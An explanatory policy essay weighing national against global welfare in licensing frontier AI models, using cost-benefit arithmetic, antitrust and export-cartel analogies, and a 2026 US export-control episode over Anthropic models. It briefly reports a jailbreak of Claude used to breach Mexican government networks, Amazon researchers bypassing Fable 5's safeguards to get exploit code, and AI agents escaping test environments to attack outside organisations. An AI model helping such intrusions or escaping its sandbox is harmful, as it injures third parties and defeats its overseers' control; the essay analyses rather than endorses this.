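# Whether regulators should weigh domestic or global welfare when licensing frontier AI models with cross-border harms

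## What licensing a frontier model involves, and whose welfare can be counted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models and offer them to customers around the world. Under a licensing system, a developer needs a government's permission to release a model, and the regulator has to weigh the model's possible benefits against its possible harms. Much of both will fall on people in other countries, who have no vote in that government's elections. The question is whether the regulator should count their gains and losses and, if so, how much weight to give them.

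A frontier model can benefit people in one country and harm people in another. From December 2025, attackers used Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, to break into Mexican government networks. They prompted it in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, find weaknesses, write code to exploit them and work out how to automate the theft, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). They took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. According to a later count reported by Live Science, they had breached nine agencies by mid-February 2026, and had also used a model from OpenAI, another American developer. Mexicans bore this loss, while the model benefited Anthropic and its paying customers, who were mostly American. The United States supplied nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according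 to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

American law did not require a licence for Claude's release. If it had, an official who counted only Americans' gains and losses would have ignored the harm from the breach of the Mexican records, except where it hurt Americans.

### What the regulator decides

A licence here means government permission that a developer needs, by law or in practice, before releasing a model or offering it to some group of users. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the term "approval regulation" and cites as precedents the American agencies that approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. The regulator can approve the release, refuse it, delay it until the developer has done more testing, or approve it with conditions.

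Licence conditions matter a good deal for harm abroad, because a regulator can vary them by customer and by place. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on deployed models, lists several that vendors now offer as working products. They include customer identity checks, output filters, limits on how fast a customer can send requests, restrictions on where the computers running the model may be located, and an off-switch.

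The licensing country is the one whose regulator decides on release, usually the country where the developer is based. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes such a regime as naturally covering systems trained on a state's territory and those of companies headquartered there. A receiving country is one whose people use the model or feel its effects, although their government did not license it. A country can be the licensing country for some models and a receiving country for others. Britain is mostly a receiving country. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), strict British rules might deprive Britons of the technology's benefits without much reducing the risk worldwide, while doing nothing would leave them exposed with few defences.

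Unlike a licence, liability applies after harm has occurred, when a victim goes to court. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, recounts how an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised awkward questions about which country's courts could hear it and which country's law would apply. If foreign victims could reliably recover their losses, developers would have to budget for harm abroad, and it would matter less whether the regulator counted it. Tran argues that liability regimes confined to one territory are increasingly unable to ensure that victims abroad are compensated.

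An export control restricts what may cross a border and who may receive it. Its usual purpose is to stop foreigners from doing damage with the goods, and it would not normally cover a release confined to the home market. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed export controls on specialised chips to keep them from countries that fail to meet common safety standards. Licensing and export control can merge in practice. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export control to suspend foreign nationals' use of two Anthropic models, then readmitted selected customers and finally lifted the order (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026).

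### Two ways of adding up

Under the national welfare standard, a regulator counts only benefits and harms to its own country's residents, while under the global welfare standard it counts those to everyone. Under either standard, the regulator has to list the kinds of benefits and harms it will count.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) measures benefits by adding the profits of the developers and of the firm that builds a product on their models to user surplus, which is what users gain from the product beyond the price they pay. A translator who would pay $50 a month for a subscription that costs $20 has a surplus of $30, and someone on a free plan keeps the whole value. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) subtracts expected harm and the real resources that the technology uses up.

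Some of that harm is an externality, meaning harm to people other than the buyer and the seller, such as the Mexican taxpayers. Some is an internality, meaning harm to users that they overlook when they choose to use the product. For example, a person who trusts a chatbot's medical advice without considering that it may be wrong will value the service too highly. A regulator who measures user surplus by what people are willing to pay will overstate the gain unless they subtract the harm that users overlooked.

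For any country *i*, write its net gain from a release as

W_i = P_i + S_i − H_i

where P is profit after costs, S is user surplus and H is expected harm, both externalities and internalities. The national standard favours release if W is positive for the licensing country. The global standard favours release if the sum of W over all countries is positive. A regulator could also take a middle course and multiply the other countries' total by some weight between zero and one before adding it to its own.

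National borders change how welfare is counted. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, the fees one firm pays another for access to a model drop out of total welfare, since one side's cost is the other side's income. That holds for the world as a whole, but not for a single country when the payment crosses its border. A payment from a customer in São Paulo to a company in San Francisco is a gain for the United States and a cost for Brazil. Read strictly, the national standard also leaves out the part of a domestic company's profit that goes to shareholders abroad. It does count the harm to residents when an outage or epidemic that begins overseas reaches the licensing country.

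None of this settles how cautious a regulator should be, meaning how much proof of H to demand and how to treat a small chance of a very large loss. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Regulators face this dilemma whether they count domestic or global welfare. An official who counts only residents might refuse a model on slender evidence that it could help someone disable the national power grid, while one who counts everyone might approve the same model because hundreds of millions of people abroad would gain from it. The global standard is not necessarily the stricter of the two, because it includes foreigners' benefits as well as their losses.

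### How the harm crosses the border

Researchers usually sort AI risks by cause or by difficulty. Bengio and colleagues divide them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Tran borrows a scheme from insurance that grades risks by their complexity and how long a response takes. Sorting risks by how the harm reaches people abroad is more useful for a licensing decision, because it shows whether the victims shared in the benefits and had any chance to refuse them.

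Some foreigners are harmed through their own use of a model. Tran gives the hypothetical example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model, and the chatbot gives patients inaccurate health information. The local company's responsibility may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. The patients also benefit from the service, so a global regulator would weigh their user surplus against their injuries. A national regulator in the United States would count neither, because it would consider only effects on American residents, such as any profit the developer made.

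Other people abroad suffer from what somebody else does with a model. The Mexican breach belongs here, and so do fraud and blackmail, which Bengio and colleagues call well documented, although systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited. Distance offers little protection. Trager and colleagues point out that AI-written propaganda and targeted phishing messages can reach people in any country. The victims get nothing from the use that hurts them and never agreed to it. (Strictly, the thieves' own gain is a kind of user surplus. It is hard to imagine a regulator giving them credit for it.)

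AI systems can also cause harm without a person directing the attack. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the European Commission asked both companies whether the incidents had affected organisations in the European Union. On 6 December 2026 Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* reported that the Commission was still studying the answers. The incidents show that AI agents can attack outsiders, but it is not yet established that they have done damage across a border. Both companies' agents broke out of test environments, so a licensing regulator who first looks at a model when the developer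 asks to release it would arrive too late. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* favours approval in several stages during development for a related reason, and warns that research itself can be dangerous.

Finally, some harms would reach every country at once. The standard example is a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help. This has not happened, but Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. The licensing country would be among the victims of such a pandemic, so even a strictly national regulator has a reason to care, though it would count only its own residents' deaths.

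### Where the users live

Anthropic publishes unusually direct figures on where people use its model. It found that the United States accounted for 21.6% of the use of Claude.ai, its consumer service, in August 2025, which leaves about 78% abroad. These are shares of use, not users, and they exclude businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. India came second, with 5.8% of use in Anthropic's sample of 975,160 conversations from one week in November 2025.

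OpenAI's figures are harder to use for this purpose because its *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by messages sent per person, which doesn't show how users divide between home and abroad. Muppidi's *OpenAI's International Conundrum* gives a worldwide total of nearly 900 million weekly users and cites an estimate by the market-research firm Sensor Tower that nearly 90% of ChatGPT's users are outside the United States and Canada. India alone had 100 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's chief executive, as reported in TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* (2026).

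Americans accounted for about a fifth of chats on Claude.ai, but the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales. The two figures do not cover the same customers. Reuters reports that about $3.8 billion of the company's $4.6 billion in 2025 revenue came from customers who pay by usage, and only $789 million came from subscriptions. Still, a US regulator who measures a model's benefits by sales will place most of them at home, while one who measures them by consumer use will place most of them abroad. Current profit is no guide, since Anthropic's operating loss for the year exceeded $8 billion. The United States' gains by then were its users' surplus and the hope of future profits.

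Foreign use is also uneven. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person tends to have about 0.7% more use relative to its working-age population, with Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea ranking highest on this measure of use. User surplus abroad therefore probably goes disproportionately to people in rich countries. Exposure to harm need not follow the same pattern, since a Mexican taxpayer who has never used Claude could still lose private records to the attackers.

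## How a licence can pass the national test while the world loses

Suppose an American developer applies for a licence to sell a coding model worldwide. Programmers would find it very useful, but thieves could use it to break into computer networks, and foreign networks are easier targets than American ones. The regulator expects the developer to make $6 billion in profit. American users would gain $4 billion in surplus, and Americans would suffer $3 billion in harm. Abroad, users would gain $5 billion in surplus, but the harm would be $15 billion.

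An official who counts only Americans adds $6 billion and $4 billion, subtracts $3 billion and gets a net gain of $7 billion, so the developer gets its licence. Foreigners gain $5 billion but lose $15 billion, which leaves them $10 billion worse off and the world as a whole $3 billion worse off. The official has made no mistake by the national welfare standard, because that standard excludes effects on foreigners.

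Giving foreigners a little weight would not change this decision. If the regulator multiplies the foreign total by a weight *w*, the release is worth 7 − 10*w* billion dollars, and the decision changes only if *w* is above 0.7. An official who valued a foreigner's dollar at half an American's would still approve the release, with a total of +$2 billion. The threshold is lower when the loss abroad is larger. If the harm abroad were $75 billion, foreigners would lose $70 billion on balance, and any weight above 0.1 would lead to a refusal.

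The regulator would still approve the licence if foreigners owned every share and none of the profit counted, because American users' gain of 4 would exceed the harm of 3 to Americans.

All these figures measure the difference the licence makes. Refusal prevents less harm if another country would license a similar model anyway. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, examines how countries can act strategically when they compete over AI rules.

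### Why the victims do not pay to stop it

In principle, foreigners could pay to keep the coding model off the market. The release is worth $7 billion to Americans and stopping it is worth $10 billion to foreigners, so any payment between those two sums would leave both sides better off. A payment of $8 billion, for example, would leave Americans $1 billion better off and foreigners $2 billion better off. The American government would have to pass the money on to the developer and its users, since they would bear the loss from a refusal.

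Such bargains are rare. Guzman (1998), in *Is International Antitrust Possible?*, thought compensating payments between countries unlikely in competition policy, where the losses are mostly higher prices and so fairly easy to value. Payments would be harder to arrange for AI, partly because the victims may live in many countries. Suppose twenty countries each expect to lose $500 million from the coding model. At least fourteen would have to pay their whole expected loss to raise $7 billion, and each would rather the others paid, because refusing the licence would protect it whether or not it had contributed.

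Many victims also cannot know in advance that they will be harmed. The Mexican taxpayers whose records thieves stole with Claude's help had no particular reason to expect the theft. And a payment buys little security if the developer can propose a slightly different model a year later. Worse, it might encourage developers to propose dangerous models to collect the money.

Some people will object that the victims have to pay to avoid being harmed. If the developer instead had to compensate foreign victims in full, the national total would drop from +7 to −8, and the release would fail the national test without any payment from abroad.

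Guzman expects governments to do better when they negotiate the issue alongside others, because a country that loses on one issue can be compensated with a concession on another. Talks between two countries look most promising, since only two governments have to agree. Two-country talks would not help much with the coding model, whose victims live in twenty countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists drawbacks of international coordination, including long negotiations, limits on national sovereignty and less room for countries to experiment with different rules.

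### The general rule

The example is one case of a general rule. Let *B* be the total worldwide benefits of a release, counting both profit and user surplus, and let *D* be the total worldwide harms. The world gains if *D/B* is less than 1.

Now let *b* be the home country's share of the benefits and *d* its share of the harms. A national regulator compares *bB* with *dD* and approves if *bB* is larger. Rearranging, it approves whenever *D/B* is less than *b/d*. It therefore approves a release that makes the world worse off when

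1 < D/B < b/d

For the coding model, total benefits are 6 + 4 + 5 = 15 and total harms are 3 + 15 = 18, so *D/B* is 1.2. Americans receive 10 of the 15 in benefits, or two-thirds, and suffer 3 of the 18 in harms, or one-sixth. Two-thirds is four times one-sixth, so if those shares stayed the same, the national regulator would approve the model until total harms reached four times total benefits. With benefits of $15 billion, it would wrongly approve the model with total harms anywhere between $15 billion and $60 billion.

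If the home country's share of the benefits equals its share of the harms, *b/d* is 1 and the error disappears. The error depends on whether the country gets a larger share of the benefits than of the harms, regardless of its size.

When a country gets a smaller share of a model's benefits than of its harms, its regulator can make the opposite mistake and refuse a licence that would leave the world better off. Suppose a developer wants to release a medical model that would mostly help patients in countries with few doctors. The model is also very good at forging insurance claims, and insurers in the developer's own country are the richest target. The table compares this model with the coding model.

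| $ billion | Coding model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | 6 | 2 |
| Home users' surplus | 4 | 3 |
| Home harm | −3 | −6 |
| National total | +7 | −1 |
| Foreign users' surplus | 5 | 9 |
| Foreign harm | −15 | −2 |
| World total | −3 | +6 |

A national regulator refuses the medical model, although the world would gain $6 billion from it. In the terms of the rule, *D/B* is 8/14, or about 0.57, while *b/d* is about 0.48. The regulator would approve the model if it gave foreigners' welfare any weight above one-seventh.

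This mistake is also easier to correct. Foreign patients would gain $9 billion beyond what they pay, so the developer could charge them more. An extra $1.5 billion of profit from abroad would raise the national total from −$1 billion to +$0.5 billion, although higher prices would drive some patients away and part of the benefit would be lost. Customers can pay for a release through the product's price, but many of the coding model's victims are not customers and have no similar way to pay for a refusal.

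An official's other biases can cancel the error by accident. Guzman considers officials who favour producers, for instance because they rely on producers for campaign money. An official who counted every dollar of profit twice would score the medical model at 4 + 3 − 6 = +1 and approve it. The same bias would make the official even more certain to approve the coding model.

It is unclear which side of the line a real model falls on. Anthropic's sales are mostly American but the use of Claude.ai is mostly foreign, so the American share of benefits depends heavily on how much of the model's value goes to the company and how much goes to its users. The home share of harms is even harder to estimate, because a company's records cover its customers and many victims are not customers.

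### Harm large enough to decide the matter at home

Under the rule, the two standards agree again once the harm is very large. If the coding model threatened $90 billion of harm and Americans still bore a sixth of it, they would lose $15 billion and gain $10 billion. The regulator would refuse the licence even without counting the harm to foreigners.

Shulman and Thornley make this kind of argument about public spending in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They expect a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe (an event that kills at least five billion people) in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

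Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts only American lives. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so an event that kills at least five billion would give each American at least a five in nine chance of dying. Cutting the risk of the event by 0.1 percentage points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, and get $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

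The same calculation applies to a licence. A model that raised the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade would cost Americans at least $646 billion. A regulator who counted only costs and benefits to Americans would refuse the licence unless Americans stood to gain more than that.

The national and global standards can still disagree, though. If Americans stood to gain $1 trillion from the model, the national regulator would approve it on these figures, even though the extra risk amounts to at least five million expected deaths worldwide, fewer than 4% of them American. Likewise, Shulman and Thornley find that a $1 trillion measure that reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

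The limit depends on assumptions that have nothing to do with foreigners. If the national regulator used the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life and discounted at 3%, an extra 0.1 points of risk would cost Americans about $1.6 trillion, and the regulator would refuse the trillion-dollar model after all.

For licensing, the weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-point estimate. Shulman and Thornley offer it as a cautious judgement about a large package of measures, and attributing a change in risk to one model would be much harder. They also assume that everyone in the world is equally likely to die, which is reasonable for an event that kills most of humanity but less so for a smaller disaster, which might largely spare the licensing country. National self-interest gives foreigners little protection against harms like the theft of the Mexican records.

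### Approval when the harm is uncertain

So far the regulator has known how large the benefits and harms are. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study what a regulator should do when it does not know this. Their model has one developer, identical households and two periods, the short run and the long run. They call harm to the user internal and harm to everyone else external. External harm grows with the number of users.

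In the model, harm rises with the square of how far the system departs from harmless behaviour. Expected harm therefore rises with uncertainty about the system's behaviour, and it is high for a system that might depart a long way in either direction, even if the best guess is that it will behave well.

In the first stage of the best policy, the regulator allows a full release if expected external harm is low and otherwise limits the developer to a test on a small number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it exposes people to more harm while it lasts. In the second stage, the regulator looks at the results and either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026, as an example of such a limited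 release, though Anthropic chose the limits itself.

In the model, a limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes. A tax fails because developers are more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator cannot see how optimistic they are. If the government bills developers for harm after it happens, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. If the government charges for expected harm in advance, it has to adjust the charge to each developer's beliefs, and developers can lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are.

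Some releases leave no chance to withdraw. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy. For an irreversible release, the regulator in the model should approve only if

u − s_i ≥ (N + x)s_e

Here *u* is what the system is worth to one user and *s_i* is the expected internal harm to that user, so the left side is the net gain from one more user. *N* is the number of households, and *s_e* is the expected external harm that one more user does to each household. The developer's exposure to external harm is *x*, which is 0 if the developer escapes it and 1 if it suffers as much as one household. The right side is the total external harm from one more user.

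Without regulation, the developer would compare the left side only with its own exposure. It can charge each user the full *u* − *s_i*, so if *x* is 0 it always releases the model.

The paper covers a single country, and Guerreiro and colleagues say in their conclusion that harms across borders call for international cooperation. They do not work out what a purely national regulator would do with such harms, but their rule is easy to extend. As an illustration, let *N* be the number of households in the world and let a share *h* of them live in the licensing country. Suppose also that the developer sells to everyone, charges each user the full *u* − *s_i* and keeps the profit at home. The gain to the home country from one more user is then still *u* − *s_i*, but its regulator counts harm to only *hN* households. It approves if

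u − s_i ≥ (hN + x)s_e

The highest external risk the regulator will tolerate rises by a factor of (*N* + *x*)/(*hN* + *x*), which is very close to 1/*h* when *x* is small. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so an American regulator who applied this rule would accept about 25 times as much risk as a global one. If the typical user gained $100, a global regulator would accept up to $100 of expected harm per user worldwide. The American regulator would accept up to $100 of expected harm to Americans per user, or $2,500 worldwide if the harm is spread evenly.

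The factor of 25 depends on the developer collecting everything that foreign users would be willing to pay. If it collected only a fifth of that, the factor would fall to about 6. If it earned nothing abroad, the factor would be 1, because the home country would have the same share of the benefits as of the harms. In this set-up, profit from foreign customers is what makes a national regulator too lenient.

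The same bias would affect testing. In the model, the right size for a test depends on how the expected value of what it may reveal compares with the net harm it does in the meantime. A regulator that leaves out foreign harm puts a higher value on a possible later release and counts less harm from the test, so it permits a larger test.

### Harm that foreign users overlook

Guerreiro and colleagues first assume that users anticipate the harm a service will do them. Someone who values a service at $100 but expects it to do them $30 of harm will pay only $70, and the lower price gives the developer some reason to reduce the harm. Users who overlook the harm will pay the full $100, so the price rises from *u* − *s_i* ($70) to *u* ($100) and the developer earns more from the same product. As a possible example, Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2025 essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues,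 and suggest that people may choose AI tools that save effort now while neglecting the long-run effects on memory and engagement.

When the user and the developer are in the same country, the extra $30 only moves from one to the other, so the higher price does not mislead a regulator who subtracts the overlooked harm. When the users live abroad, a national regulator counts the payment as a gain but ignores the harm.

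Suppose 10 million people abroad each pay $100 for a subscription that is worth $100 to them but also does them $120 of harm that they do not notice. Ignoring costs, the developer gains $1 billion. The users lose $1.2 billion, because the value of the subscription only offsets its price. The national test shows a gain of $1 billion, but the world is $200 million worse off.

If the same 10 million people lived in the licensing country, its regulator would count both the gain and the harm, find a net loss of $200 million and refuse the licence. If these people knew about the harm, none of them would subscribe at any price, because the harm to them would exceed the value of the service, so the whole billion-dollar gain depends on their not knowing.

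The national test gives a regulator an incentive to protect users at home but not abroad. A warning label, for example, would protect users and reduce sales. Under the national test, the label may be worth requiring for domestic customers, but for foreign customers it counts only as lost profit. The same is true of a design that makes a chatbot less habit-forming, if the developer can build separate versions for home and export.

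### Mergers and export cartels

Lawyers and economists first worked out this problem in competition law. A merger between two firms may let them raise prices, which costs their customers more than the firms gain. It may also make production cheaper, which helps both the firms and their customers. A competition authority must decide whether the merger does more good than harm, much as an AI regulator must with a model release.

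Guzman begins with a country that makes a product and exports all of it. A merger would raise its firms' profits by $100 and cost foreign consumers $130. The exporting country approves, and the world loses $30. A second merger would raise profits by $130 in all and, after savings in production, leave foreign consumers $60 worse off. The world would gain $70, but the importing country blocks the merger if it can, because it counts only its own consumers.

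Guzman extends the examples to countries that both produce and consume, as most do. A country with 70% of world production and 50% of world consumption will count 70% of the profits and 50% of the consumers' losses, so its competition policy will be too lenient. If those shares are reversed, its policy will be too strict. A country with 75% of both will choose the policy that is best for the world, as in the case where *b* equals *d*, even though its officials give no weight to people abroad.

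The outcome also depends on whether importing countries can apply their laws to foreign firms. If they can, no merger that lowers world welfare goes ahead, because at least one country loses from it and can block it. Countries also block some mergers that would benefit the world. If importing countries can't apply their laws to foreign firms, policy is too lenient everywhere, and a country may approve a merger that leaves it worse off. In one of Guzman's examples, a local firm would gain $100 by joining an international merger, and local consumers would lose $125. If the government keeps the firm out, the foreign firms merge anyway and local consumers still lose $80. The government approves, because a net loss of $25 is better than a loss of $80.

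In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 1993, nineteen American states and many private parties accused a group of insurers, including reinsurers in London, of breaking American competition law. British law allowed what the London firms had done. Most of the harm was in the United States and much of the profit was in Britain, as the theory predicts. The court applied American law, reasoning that the firms could have obeyed both countries' laws at once.

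Other economists, including Head and Ries in 1997 and Horn and Levinsohn in 2001, have modelled mergers in open economies. *Antitrust in Open Economies* criticises this work for studying one industry at a time, as if the industry were small and competition were weak nowhere else. The sums for the coding model have a similar limitation because they treat a single release in isolation, although a frontier model may change wages, prices and competition in many industries at once.

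Export cartels give more direct evidence, because here governments have written the national standard into law. A cartel is a group of firms that agree on prices or output instead of competing. The Webb-Pomerene Act, which the US Congress passed in 1918, exempts associations of American exporters from part of the country's competition law, provided that they exist solely for export trade. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Promotion of Export Trade* covers goods on their way to a foreign country and excludes selling for consumption within the United States. (Because it refers to goods, wares and merchandise, it would probably not cover subscriptions to an AI model.)

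The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) receives the associations' filings and investigates operations that may harm competition within the United States. Its task does not cover higher prices for foreign buyers. In May 2005 the FTC's *Webb-Pomerene Act Filings* listed seven registered associations, whose members sold products such as cotton, soda ash, dried fruit, paperboard and phosphate chemicals. The exemption is still in use, and the FTC lists a 2025 filing from an association of date exporters.

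Congress went further in 1982 with two laws. The first let exporters apply for a certificate that protects them from criminal prosecution and triple damages if they can show that their plans will not have harmful effects in the United States. The US Department of Commerce still runs the programme. The second exempted export business from the main American competition statute unless it has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect on American commerce.

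These US exemptions show that a government may knowingly permit conduct abroad that it forbids at home, and Guzman mentions similar laws in Britain, Germany and Japan. The exemptions are weaker evidence of how much damage results. Webb-Pomerene associations were never popular, partly because the government and private parties could still challenge them for going beyond the exemption. Buyers who face an export cartel can also often switch to another supplier, an option that victims of a cyberattack don't have.

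## Whose harms current AI approval rules count

In its export-cartel laws, the US Congress said openly that harm to foreigners did not matter. The main AI regimes are less explicit. None of them requires officials to ignore harm abroad, and most have no licensing requirement. Whose harm counts has to be inferred from how each law defines harm, where it applies and what reasons officials give when they use it.

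### The United States

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and officials would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

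Section 3(c) of Trump's order provides that nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump gave national purposes for the order, which were to confront threats to "our country", protect American intellectual property and lead an "America First cybersecurity effort". His examples of infrastructure that needs better defences are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and he does not mention harm to people in other countries.

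A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to defend computer networks.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence from the Commerce Department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban extended to foreigners inside the United States and to the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

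The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withholding Fable 5 did little to prevent this harm to Americans or anyone else.

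Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman lists two other explanations that have circulated, besides the Amazon report: a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

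#### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern. Officials worried most about China and Russia, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

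Both grounds concern the security of the United States. Chinese or Russian intelligence officers might well use a hacking model against Mexico or Kenya too, but the department did not have to show that they would, or count the damage if they did. The 2018 Act lists US foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights", among the purposes of export controls, so Lutnick could also have cited harm to people abroad, but he did not.

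The order was also much broader than the danger it cited. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner, a scope Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The department had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority.

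If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as Lutnick wrote it, an American criminal could still have used Fable 5 to attack networks abroad, while a hospital in Toronto could not have used it to find flaws in its own network. A regulator trying to prevent harm to foreigners would hardly write such an order. It makes sense as a way to protect Americans from foreign attackers that gives little or no weight to what foreign users would lose. That loss could have been large, since most use of Claude.ai is outside the United States.

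In June the restriction also applied to Americans, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. According to HSF Kramer, another law firm, Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, Anthropic could apply a future order only to foreigners.

#### Who got access back, and when

Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return first, on 26 June, for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. His letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list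 "at any time".

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, also to a small group of partners. It had planned a general release but held back at the government's request. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that these steps amount to a licensing system without a statute. Kessler's testimony gives the argument some support. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

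Anthropic's notice of 30 June shows that the department lifted the controls on both models that day, although Business Standard described Mythos 5 as still restricted after the controls on Fable 5 were lifted. Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the public, came back only for the American organisations approved on 26 June. Anthropic could legally export it, but was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners at home and abroad. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that on 1 July a European Commission spokesman was hoping for more talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos.

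Foreigners gained something from the episode. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and it applies to users everywhere. The filter makes Fable 5 less useful to attackers whether their targets are in the United States or abroad. But the government stated its aim in terms of US interests. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with them, according to Fortune (2026).

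#### The critics

The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* found "an unpleasant nationalistic tinge" in the government's decisions. In its view, officials had made clear throughout that Americans' access to AI came before foreigners'. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares American control of the best models to Iran's position on the Strait of Hormuz. Other countries now have to choose between building on models they could lose at any time and using weaker ones, mostly from China. A United Arab Emirates official told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls rather than have them "imposed".

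These critics object to lost benefits. Few people complained that the government had ignored the damage American models might do abroad. In Congress, even the benefits to foreigners got little attention. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick twelve questions about the order. They asked about its legal basis, the technical evidence and whether other models had the same abilities, but not about users or victims in other countries. They cited American competitiveness and national security as the reasons for their interest.

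The administration's best defence is that a model that can break into computer networks resembles a weapon, and governments do not normally weigh what foreign buyers lose when they restrict weapons. That defence is reasonable for buyers in hostile states but weaker for those in Canada or Britain, and Lutnick gave no separate reason for including those countries.

#### The August framework

The administration completed the voluntary framework at the start of August and showed it to selected companies without publishing it. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risks". Several officials share the review, and no single office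 is in charge.

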